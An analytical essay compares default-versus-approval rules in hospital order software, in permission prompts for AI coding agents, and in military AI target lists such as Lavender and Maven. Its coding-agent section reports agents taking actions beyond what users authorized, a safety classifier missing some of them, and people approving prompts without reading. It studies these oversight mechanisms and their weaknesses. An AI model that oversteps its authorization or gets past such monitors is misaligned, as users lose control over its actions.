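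The university's health system later made generics the default throughout. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, put the resulting share of generics in primary care at over 98 percent, about the same as the consent rate in opt-out countries. But here a doctor signed every prescription. A generic has the same active ingredient as the brand, so doctors rarely have a reason to refuse it, and their near-total acceptance may reflect agreement as much as inattention.

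### How many tablets

The number of tablets in an opioid prescription is a better test because doctors can prescribe too many, leaving a surplus that the patient or someone else may misuse, or too few, leaving the patient in pain.

Delgado and colleagues studied a software change in two emergency departments. Clinicians had to type in the number of tablets under the old system. The new one listed an order for 10 tablets first and an order for 20 second, and clinicians could change either. The study covered 3,264 prescriptions for one common painkiller over 41 weeks. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6 to 43.3 percent, but the average number of tablets prescribed did not change.

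The average stayed the same partly because orders shifted toward the default from both above and below. Orders for 11 to 20 tablets became less common, but orders for fewer than ten also fell, by 5 percentage points. Some patients who would have received six tablets presumably received ten.

A clinician who looked beyond the short list found another default, of 28 tablets, which the health system had set for all its departments. Before the change, 4 percent of prescriptions for more than 20 tablets were for exactly 28, and afterward half were. Patients are unlikely to have changed so much in a few months, so many clinicians must have accepted a number they would not otherwise have chosen.

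Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, ran a randomized test at two California emergency departments. Every four weeks for 20 weeks, they randomly set each department's default to five, ten or 15 tablets, or left the field blank. According to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020), nobody told the staff about the study or the changes, so the clinicians could not have been trying to please the researchers. Physician's Weekly reports the main result, from 4,320 prescriptions by 104 professionals:

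change in average prescription ≈ 0.19 × change in default

Raising the default from five tablets to 15 would therefore add about two tablets to the average prescription. This could happen because every clinician shifts a little toward the default, or because about a fifth of prescriptions follow it completely while the rest ignore it. The cluster of prescriptions for exactly ten tablets in Pennsylvania suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. If so, nobody really decided on the quantity in a minority of prescriptions, which can't be seen from the modest average.

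In Fernandez's *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (2020), the study's senior author, Maria Raven, calls it striking that the default influenced doctors who knew the risks of opioids and were generally careful with them. But Wang, in *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing*, notes that the researchers did not record why patients needed the drugs, so the trial can't show whether the smaller prescriptions were better.

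### Prescribing in the Bronx

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, ran a larger trial at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in New York. They randomly assigned half of the sites a default of ten tablets, while the other half kept their existing settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. The analysis covered new prescriptions for 21,331 patients.

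The share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose from 38.3 to 54.1 percent at the sites with the new default, and from 28.4 to 36.0 percent at the control sites. Without the control sites, the default's effect would have been overestimated at almost 16 percentage points. After adjusting for the trend at the control sites and for differences among patients and prescribers, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the default raised the share by 7.6 points and reduced the average prescription by about two tablets.

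The general decline in opioid prescribing makes studies without a control group hard to interpret. One health system in Connecticut cut its default opioid prescription after surgery from 30 pills to 12, and the amount prescribed fell by more than 15 percent. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* reports that the average prescription was 35 percent smaller over the following five years. But the number of opioid prescriptions statewide fell by 20 percent between 2017 and 2021, so the new default probably caused only part of the reduction.

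In the Bronx, patients at the sites with the lower default were not significantly more likely to need another prescription, visit an emergency department or be admitted to a hospital within 30 days. However, an exploratory analysis found a possible problem with the most strictly regulated opioids in the trial. The lower default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 percentage points higher for patients taking these drugs than for those taking other opioids, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. Exploratory comparisons often produce false positives, but this result is plausible because ten tablets may be enough for most patients and too few for those in the worst pain.

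A default for a narrower group of patients can fit them better. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, studied 237 adolescents and young adults who had their tonsils removed. Their hospital lowered the default from 30 doses to 12, based on how much patients had reported taking. Prescribing changed by 46 percentage points relative to controls, far more than in the Bronx. Surgeons may have followed the default more readily because it suited a single operation, though the trial was not randomized.

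### Defaults that correct neglect

A good default can also help patients whom clinicians have treated less well. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, published in 2025, examined a switch that made a 90-day supply the default for statins. The share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7 to 91.7 percent. Before the switch, Black and Hispanic patients, patients from poorer areas, and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were less likely to get the longer supply. Afterward these gaps closed, except that Hispanic patients remained 6.9 percentage points behind non-Hispanic white patients, down from 19.9.

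The longer supply could have wasted drugs if doctors often changed the prescription before it ran out. They changed the type or strength for 2.8 percent of patients before the switch and 2.6 percent after it, so there was no sign of this waste. With the default, clinicians didn't have to remember to make a choice that suited nearly everyone.

But a default does not necessarily create a lasting habit. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a 2023 review, describes an attempt to get doctors to order a platelet count, a blood test related to clotting, after transfusions. They ordered it for 7 percent of patients before it became the default, 59.4 percent while it was the default, and 7.5 percent after the researchers reversed the change. How often the doctors ordered the test depended mainly on how someone else had configured the form.

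### Automatic consultations

*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule much closer to the veto rule. Palliative care specialists relieve symptoms and help seriously ill patients decide what treatment they want. Under usual care at the 11 US hospitals in the trial, a clinician had to order a consultation with these specialists. The trial made ordering one the default for every eligible patient, and clinicians could opt out. Eligible patients were at least 65 and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The hospitals switched to the new default at different times, a design called a stepped-wedge trial.

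The main analysis included 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days. Consultations rose from 16.6 percent of patients under usual care to 43.9 percent under the default, and took place about a day earlier. Clinicians canceled fewer than 10 percent of the default orders, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*. If the hospitals placed an order for every patient in the default group, many orders stood without leading to a consultation:

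patients with an uncanceled order but no consultation > 90 − 43.9 ≈ 46 percent

HealthDay suggests that staffing may explain the shortfall, since a specialist still had to see each patient and the trial did not require hospitals to hire more specialists. The default removed one human decision but not the work that followed. A strike system that accepted nominations unless someone objected could likewise produce more targets than the people responsible for firing could review.

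The National Institute on Aging, which supported the research, interprets the low cancellation rate as a sign that clinicians will probably find the opt-out process acceptable. But an order may stay in place only because nobody noticed it, and the same is true of an uncanceled strike countdown.

The default did not significantly shorten hospital stays, the trial's primary outcome. The median stay was 0.5 percent shorter (95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 percent shorter to 2.5 percent longer). HealthDay reports that stays were almost 10 percent shorter among patients who got a consultation because of the default. If those patients made up about 27 percent of the group, which is the difference between the two consultation rates, a 10 percent reduction for them would shorten stays by about 2.7 percent overall. This is within the confidence interval, but the estimate for all patients deserves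 more weight because it requires fewer assumptions about who would have seen a specialist anyway.

The default also affected more serious decisions than whether to hold a consultation. Patients in the default group had 1.4 times the odds of leaving the hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and 1.3 times the odds of going to a hospice, while deaths in the hospital were similar. Courtright and colleagues count these changes as improvements in care, which is reasonable if the consultations helped patients get what they wanted. The results also show that a default at an early step can change later decisions that people still make themselves. A default that put more targets on a list might similarly lead to more attacks, even if every shot still needed approval.

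A veto default suits these consultations because an unwanted one does little harm. The specialist loses some time, and the patient can decline. But a patient who misses a consultation may die before another can be arranged.

### When software selects the patients

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which an algorithm selected the patients, a step that resembles target nomination. The algorithm searched the health records of a community cancer network and identified 562 patients with advanced cancer. In the intervention group, a palliative care order was the default, and clinicians who opted out had to give a reason. In that group, 44 percent of patients received a consultation, compared with 8 percent under usual care, and 6 percent received systemic cancer treatment, such as chemotherapy, near the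 end of life, compared with 16 percent.

The trial tested the default and the required reason together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Having to give a reason makes a veto more deliberate, but it also makes objecting harder than staying silent. In a hospital, that may stop a doctor from casually dismissing a useful consultation. In a strike system, it would burden an operator who has a well-founded doubt but too little time to explain it. A designer worried about wrongful strikes would require a reason for approving a strike rather than for vetoing one.

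### Making the clinician choose

A hospital can remove a default that influences experts too much. In *By Default*, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018) studied an emergency department that removed a default of 20 opioid tablets, so that clinicians had to enter a number. They concluded that the old default may have worked against the best care by making prescriptions more uniform. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) found less opioid prescribing in another emergency department in the four months after it removed a default than in the four months before. The study had no control group, though, and the Bronx trial shows how much prescribing can fall without any change to the default.

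Removing a default can also have the opposite effect. Delgado and colleagues cite an emergency department where prescriptions grew after it removed a default of 15 tablets. These results are compatible if the defaults differed from what clinicians would have chosen. Removing a default higher than their usual choice should make prescriptions smaller, and removing a lower one should make them larger. Active choice gives clinicians' habits more influence, but it does not reliably make clinicians more cautious.

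There is less evidence about active choice for an entire intervention than for a quantity on a form. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) is the registration of a study at six University of Pennsylvania hospitals. When a patient has a high risk of dying within six months, the software asks clinicians to choose whether to provide palliative care themselves, call in a specialist or defer the care. The researchers planned to enroll 16,000 patients and finish by June 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

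Because clinicians can defer, this is not a pure active choice. A clinician who defers has answered the prompt, but the patient still gets no palliative care for now.

### An antibiotic that stopped

Most of these studies began with a default that researchers expected to improve care. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, instead analyzed 324 reports of errors or unsafe conditions related to defaults in health record software. The largest groups were 200 timing errors, 71 wrong doses and 28 orders ended inappropriately by an automatic stop.

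*Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* (2013) reproduces the incident report from one of the cases that caused harm. A doctor ordered an antibiotic for a patient one evening, and the order went into the system with a default stop time of 48 hours. Someone returned the first dose to the pharmacy that evening, but the patient received the next two on schedule. Nobody renewed the order, so it dropped off the patient's list of current drugs, and the patient received no antibiotic for two days. On the third day, the patient's temperature rose to 102.3°F (39.1°C). The staff called the doctor, who ordered the antibiotic to continue.

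A doctor had to order the antibiotic, as under the approval rule, but the software would stop it unless someone intervened, as under the veto rule. The stop was more automatic than a palliative care consultation because no specialist had to act before it took effect. The incident report mentions no warning before the order expired. If there was none, the staff had 48 hours to renew the order but no prompt to do so.

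An automatic stop is meant to prevent patients from taking a drug for longer than they need because everyone has forgotten about it. Whether silence should end a treatment depends on whether it is worse to stop a drug the patient needs or to continue one the patient doesn't. An expiry time on permission to attack would work like an automatic abort. It could prevent some wrongful strikes, but it could also leave troops without air support they still needed.

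Other errors happened even though a clinician had approved the order. One patient received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted a default dose that was higher than intended. Another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the previous dose. In a third case, a pre-checked box assigned an antidiuretic (a drug that reduces urine output) to the respiratory therapy team, which did not give it. The nurses thought that team was giving it, and the patient missed five doses.

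### How often defaults go wrong

Four of the 324 reports described harm, all of it temporary. The Authority classified 314 reports as errors that did not hurt the patient and the other six as unsafe conditions. These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody counted how many orders used a default. Rishi Agrawal, a Chicago pediatric hospitalist interviewed about the findings, also noted that the figures exclude cases where the same software had prevented a mistake.

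The analysis probably also missed many default errors. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts started with 1,249 reports from 2004 to 2013, kept the 487 that contained the word "default", and confirmed 324 as relevant. A nurse who reported a wrong dose without realizing that the software had supplied it would not have used the word "default".

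The reports are more useful for showing how defaults cause errors. Of the 168 that identified the source of the wrong information, 128 involved someone failing to change a default. In 19, a user had rejected the default by entering another value, but the software overwrote that value with the default. In another 16, a user left part of an order blank and the software filled it in.

A second person sometimes catches these mistakes. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* draws on interviews with hospital doctors and pharmacists, who described prescribers accidentally accepting default orders that pharmacists then had to correct. One doctor's impression was that 30 to 40 percent of pharmacists' messages concerned doses that differed from the standard one. The problem was worst on admissions wards, where doctors need to record the dose a patient already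 takes. That dose is a fact about the individual patient, and the usual dose is a poor substitute for it. Whether a truck is a launcher is likewise a fact about that particular truck, however often similar trucks have turned out to be launchers.

Clinicians who choose for themselves also make mistakes, but these tend to vary from patient to patient. A bad default repeats one mistake wherever nobody corrects it:

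errors from a default = orders × share for which the default is wrong × share of those that nobody corrects

If a default is wrong for 5 percent of 10,000 orders and clinicians miss 40 percent of those cases, it causes 200 errors. A hospital can reduce this number by choosing a better default or by getting clinicians to check more carefully. A better default helps even when nobody checks, but only if the hospital keeps it up to date. Nine of the Pennsylvania reports described defaults that no longer matched current practice.

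Agrawal's hospital lists common drugs in its order sets but does not pre-select them, so clinicians have to select each one they want. He warns that software requiring too many clicks tempts people to accept defaults just to finish. The Authority suggests making it easy to tell what a person entered from what the software supplied. On a strike console, this could mean marking the recommended weapon and aim point as unconfirmed until the operator had checked them. Each confirmation would take a few of the ninety seconds before the truck reached the wood, so the designer would have to decide which values were most likely to be wrong and most dangerous if they were.

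## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer. It proposes whole actions, whereas hospital software fills in parts of an order that a clinician has begun. If a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug in a website, it may read the code, change several files, run tests and try again, which can take dozens of actions.

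In the most cautious arrangement, the agent shows the user a permission prompt before each edit or command and waits for an answer, as under the approval rule. The user can instead turn on automatic approval and watch the agent work, interrupting if something looks wrong. This resembles the veto rule, but there is usually no veto window, so an interruption can stop only later actions. That makes it closer to level 7 on the Sheridan-Verplank scale than to level 6.

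### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops, typically about 45 seconds.

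Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check actions beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when needed. The figures fit this explanation, because if experienced users had stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less.

But the size of the change is uncertain. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some new users may not yet have found the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And a turn can include more actions when nobody has to approve each one, so interruptions per action may not have risen.

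The most experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People this enthusiastic may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Users mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than vetoing a dangerous action. The most common reason, accounting for 32 percent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Sixty-five percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

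### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suggests that many people are clicking without reading. They may be, but the approval rate depends on the proposals as well as on the reviewer:

share approved = 1 − [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of proposals that the user should reject, c is the chance that the user rejects a bad proposal, and f is the chance that the user rejects a good one. Suppose users reject 30 prompts out of 1,000. If those 30 were the only bad ones, the users made no mistakes. If 200 were bad and the users caught only 30, 170 bad actions went ahead. The approval rate is 97 percent in both cases, and Anthropic's usage data don't include b.

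Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan gives a programmer much more to disagree with than a request to run a routine test, so this rate doesn't show that users neglect the other prompts.

Surveys provide more direct evidence of inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

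In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, not a significant difference. Careful programmers may reasonably concentrate on the code, since that is what they will deliver. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

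Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts.

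They also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by reviewing requests more closely or adding safeguards, and found none. This counts against the more reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's data, although a developer who approves carelessly may still watch what the agent does next. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior. People are more likely to exaggerate their care than their carelessness, so inattention may be more common than the surveys suggest.

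Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effects of the action clear. Some reports involved both. To tell which setting was more dangerous, we would also need to know how many sessions used each. But the 31 cases show that users can consent to an action when the prompt doesn't give them enough information, a problem that airline pilots also had in Olson and Sarter's simulator.

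### Tests with known bad proposals

Measuring how well people review proposals requires knowing which proposals are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones and 40 percent of the others.

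Not all of those 40 percent were mistakes. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but a traveler might welcome. However, about a third also let it read their bank transactions or permanently delete an old work file.

A second group saw only ten prompts because a model had already approved eight safe actions. These participants allowed 46 percent of the unrequested actions, so fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably more careful. But the experiment is a weak test of fatigue because even the first group made only 18 decisions.

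A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. About 60 percent of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group, nearly all after a participant approved a prompt. Yan recruited some participants only for this group, so the comparison with the other groups wasn't fully randomized. Still, choosing to be asked didn't ensure that participants decided carefully.

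Anthropic ran a larger test with 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work might do better. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product, replacing most human approvals with automated review. Low stakes can't easily explain why people did worse later in a session. That may have happened because careless testers clicked faster and so reached more prompts.

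Anthropic's testers rejected a far smaller share of bad proposals than Yan's participants, who rejected about 60 percent. One reason may be that more than a third of the proposals in Yan's experiment were bad, whereas the testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Weapons operators with an accurate target recognizer would be in the testers' position, and would get less practice at rejecting proposals as the recognizer improved.

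People who watch an agent and interrupt it have different difficulties. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail but often missed silent faults while feeling confident that the code was right. A misidentified truck in a target nomination would be a silent fault.

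Agents can also act too quickly for people to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. The paper reports that supervision made people less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, though this left some tasks unfinished. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

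### Prompts only for some actions

Software companies have developed coding agents that ask permission for only some actions. The simplest design approves low-risk actions automatically and asks the user about the rest. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how users of the company's coding agent can also approve either one action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session. Newer designs add a second AI model that reviews the riskier actions before any human sees them.

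| Design | What runs without a human answer | What waits for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | Nothing | Every action |
| Automatic approval | Every action | Nothing |
| Prompt by risk | Low-risk actions | Higher-risk actions |
| Review by a second model | Low-risk actions and those the model approves | Some actions the model refuses |

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within the project, because programmers can review and reverse those changes later. A model called a classifier checks most other actions and allows or blocks each one. If it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans.

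OpenAI's Codex first confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer that limits the damage it can do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. A second agent reviews the other 720, approves 713 and rejects seven. The coding agent finds a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and asks the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had 720 prompts instead of three.

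There is a safety argument for reducing the number of prompts, as well as one of convenience. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because each request uses up some of the person's attention. Anthropic's test can illustrate when this would be true. Suppose a user catches 17 percent of dangerous actions when there are few prompts and 5 percent when there are many. If a filter passes on a share r of the dangerous actions, and all the others go ahead, fewer prompts are safer when:

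0.17 × r > 0.05, or r > 0.29

Even a filter that missed two thirds of the dangerous actions would therefore be better than prompting for everything. This result depends on how poor human review is. If users caught 80 percent of dangerous actions however many prompts they saw, any filter that missed some of them would make things worse.

In the test with paid testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have raised this only to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught six commands that the classifier allowed.

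In an earlier, less favorable evaluation, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized (95 percent confidence interval roughly 9 to 30 percent). It often identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing careful human review with this classifier would arguably be a step backward.

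With any of these designs, as with Patriot in 2003, a classification error can put an action under the wrong default. If the software mistakes a dangerous command for a routine one, the user never gets a prompt.

Another option is batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows the user all its changes together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this because people can judge related changes better when they see them together. Batch review works for code because the user can still discard the whole batch.

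### Undoing an edit

Programmers normally use version control, which stores earlier copies of their files, so they can reverse most bad edits in seconds. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. The company notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it.

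Experienced programmers' move from approving an agent's actions to interrupting them is poor evidence that interrupting would be adequate for strikes. A programmer who interrupts an agent after one bad edit can usually restore the file and prevent the next mistake, while an operator who interrupts a series of strikes after the first wrongful one can only prevent the next. The 0.8 percent of actions that are irreversible would be a better comparison, but Anthropic doesn't report how often users approve or interrupt them. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

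Delay also usually does less harm in software. If a programmer leaves a prompt unanswered for an hour, the agent can still make the same edit afterward, whereas a rocket launcher may be gone before anyone approves a strike.

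## Human approval of machine-generated target lists

The Israeli and US militaries both use software to help nominate targets, and both say that people make the final decision to attack, which is formally a rule of affirmative consent. But software can add people and buildings to a list much faster than anyone can investigate them, and officers under pressure to keep attacking may approve each one after a few seconds. Critics argue that such approval works like a veto system in which nobody objects.

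### Lavender

The best-known example is the Israeli program Lavender. The main account of it, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), is a joint investigation with its sister publication Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for people with similar traits. Officers set the score above which someone became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people.

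In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence against the target, find his house and find out when he was there. After the Hamas attack of October 7, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, which made the list far too long for the old procedure. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence.

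According to the sources, the only remaining check on a suspected junior militant's identity was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Hearing the person's voice was usually enough. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20-second figure seems to be his estimate alone, although another article on +972 Magazine's site attributes it to "intelligence officers", in the plural.

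This check could not reveal that Lavender had marked a man in error. B. said that most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Other sources said Lavender had also marked police officers, civil defense workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname in error.

A 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were marked wrongly. The number of wrongful strikes is unknown, because the sources did not say how many people on the list the army attacked. The error rate would also have changed with the threshold, so a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one. B. said that when targets ran short, officers accepted lower scores, and at times the program began marking police and civil defense workers.

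The sources also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of the lists about two weeks in. The sources said the practice had stopped by April 2024, partly because of American pressure.

One officer defended the short check on the ground that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. But time was not short in the way it is for an operator watching a truck approach a wood. Whether a man belongs to Hamas is unlikely to change overnight, so analysts could have investigated him before anyone began tracking him to his house. Suppose they had spent ten minutes on each person:

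37,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 6,200 hours

Twenty analysts working eight hours a day would have needed about 39 days to review the targets at ten minutes each. The old procedure probably took longer than ten minutes per target, so this estimate is low, but it suggests that the shortage of time came mainly from staffing and the demand for targets. B. recalled superiors shouting at officers to bring them more targets.

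### The Israeli reply and what others have confirmed

The IDF, Israel's military, denied in a reply to The Guardian that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Commanders must also weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage. UPI (2024) reports that a military spokesman publicly defended the software on April 7.

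Much of this reply describes what the rules require, so it and the officers' accounts of what they did could both be true. The denial that any system makes predictions is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The unit had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

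The presentation also described the method, positive unlabeled learning. The algorithm gets examples of people the army already suspects and data on many others whom nobody has labeled. It then looks for people who resemble the first group. Since nobody has confirmed who in the second group is a civilian, the army would find it hard to measure how often the tool marks civilians by mistake.

An article archived by the AI Incident Database quotes an earlier Israeli statement acknowledging "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place. This matches what +972 Magazine's sources said about "Where's Daddy?", a program that tracked people to their homes. But Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military had used any of these tools.

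There is therefore good evidence that a scoring tool exists, but the 20 seconds, the check for men and the 10 percent error rate still rest on the officers' testimony. That testimony deserves some weight because several of the officers were describing their own unflattering conduct. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

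### Approval steps in Maven

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data. AI models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and people can confirm or correct the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a marked target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

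In the demonstration, a human validates the label, chooses the target and orders the strike, as the approval rule requires. But a demonstration can't show how long these steps take in a war, or whether the same person performs all three. If one person does, choosing the target and ordering the strike add little protection against a mistake in validating the label.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigor. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting staff of about 20 matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project behind Maven, says that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and only about 3 percent analyzing it. These figures allow a rough check:

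2,000 people × 3 percent = 60 people's worth of analysis

Twenty people who did nothing but analyze would provide only a third of that. Cukor's percentages are an offhand estimate and may not apply to that staff. But if they are even roughly right, Maven cannot have cut the staff that much just by gathering data. It must also have done some of the analysis, or the smaller staff must have done less of it.

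### The first day in Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. Official statements about the role of AI are brief. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools were cutting work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He did not name any system. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. He also cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

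Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at 1,000, and CSIS puts it at more than 1,000. The Washington Post reported that Maven was generating and ranking targets. Al-Monitor (2026) writes that Maven can be assumed to have played a central role, an inference from the pace of the strikes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

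A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on an approval, because many people can review targets at once and can start before the war. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying other reporting, writes that Central Command's intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets. Reviewers may have spent weeks carefully studying some of those struck on the first day and not looked at others for years.

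### The school at Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has investigated but has not released its report. Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to civilian protection staff and overreliance on AI.

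Nobody has publicly established that a machine nominated the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, but adds that the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

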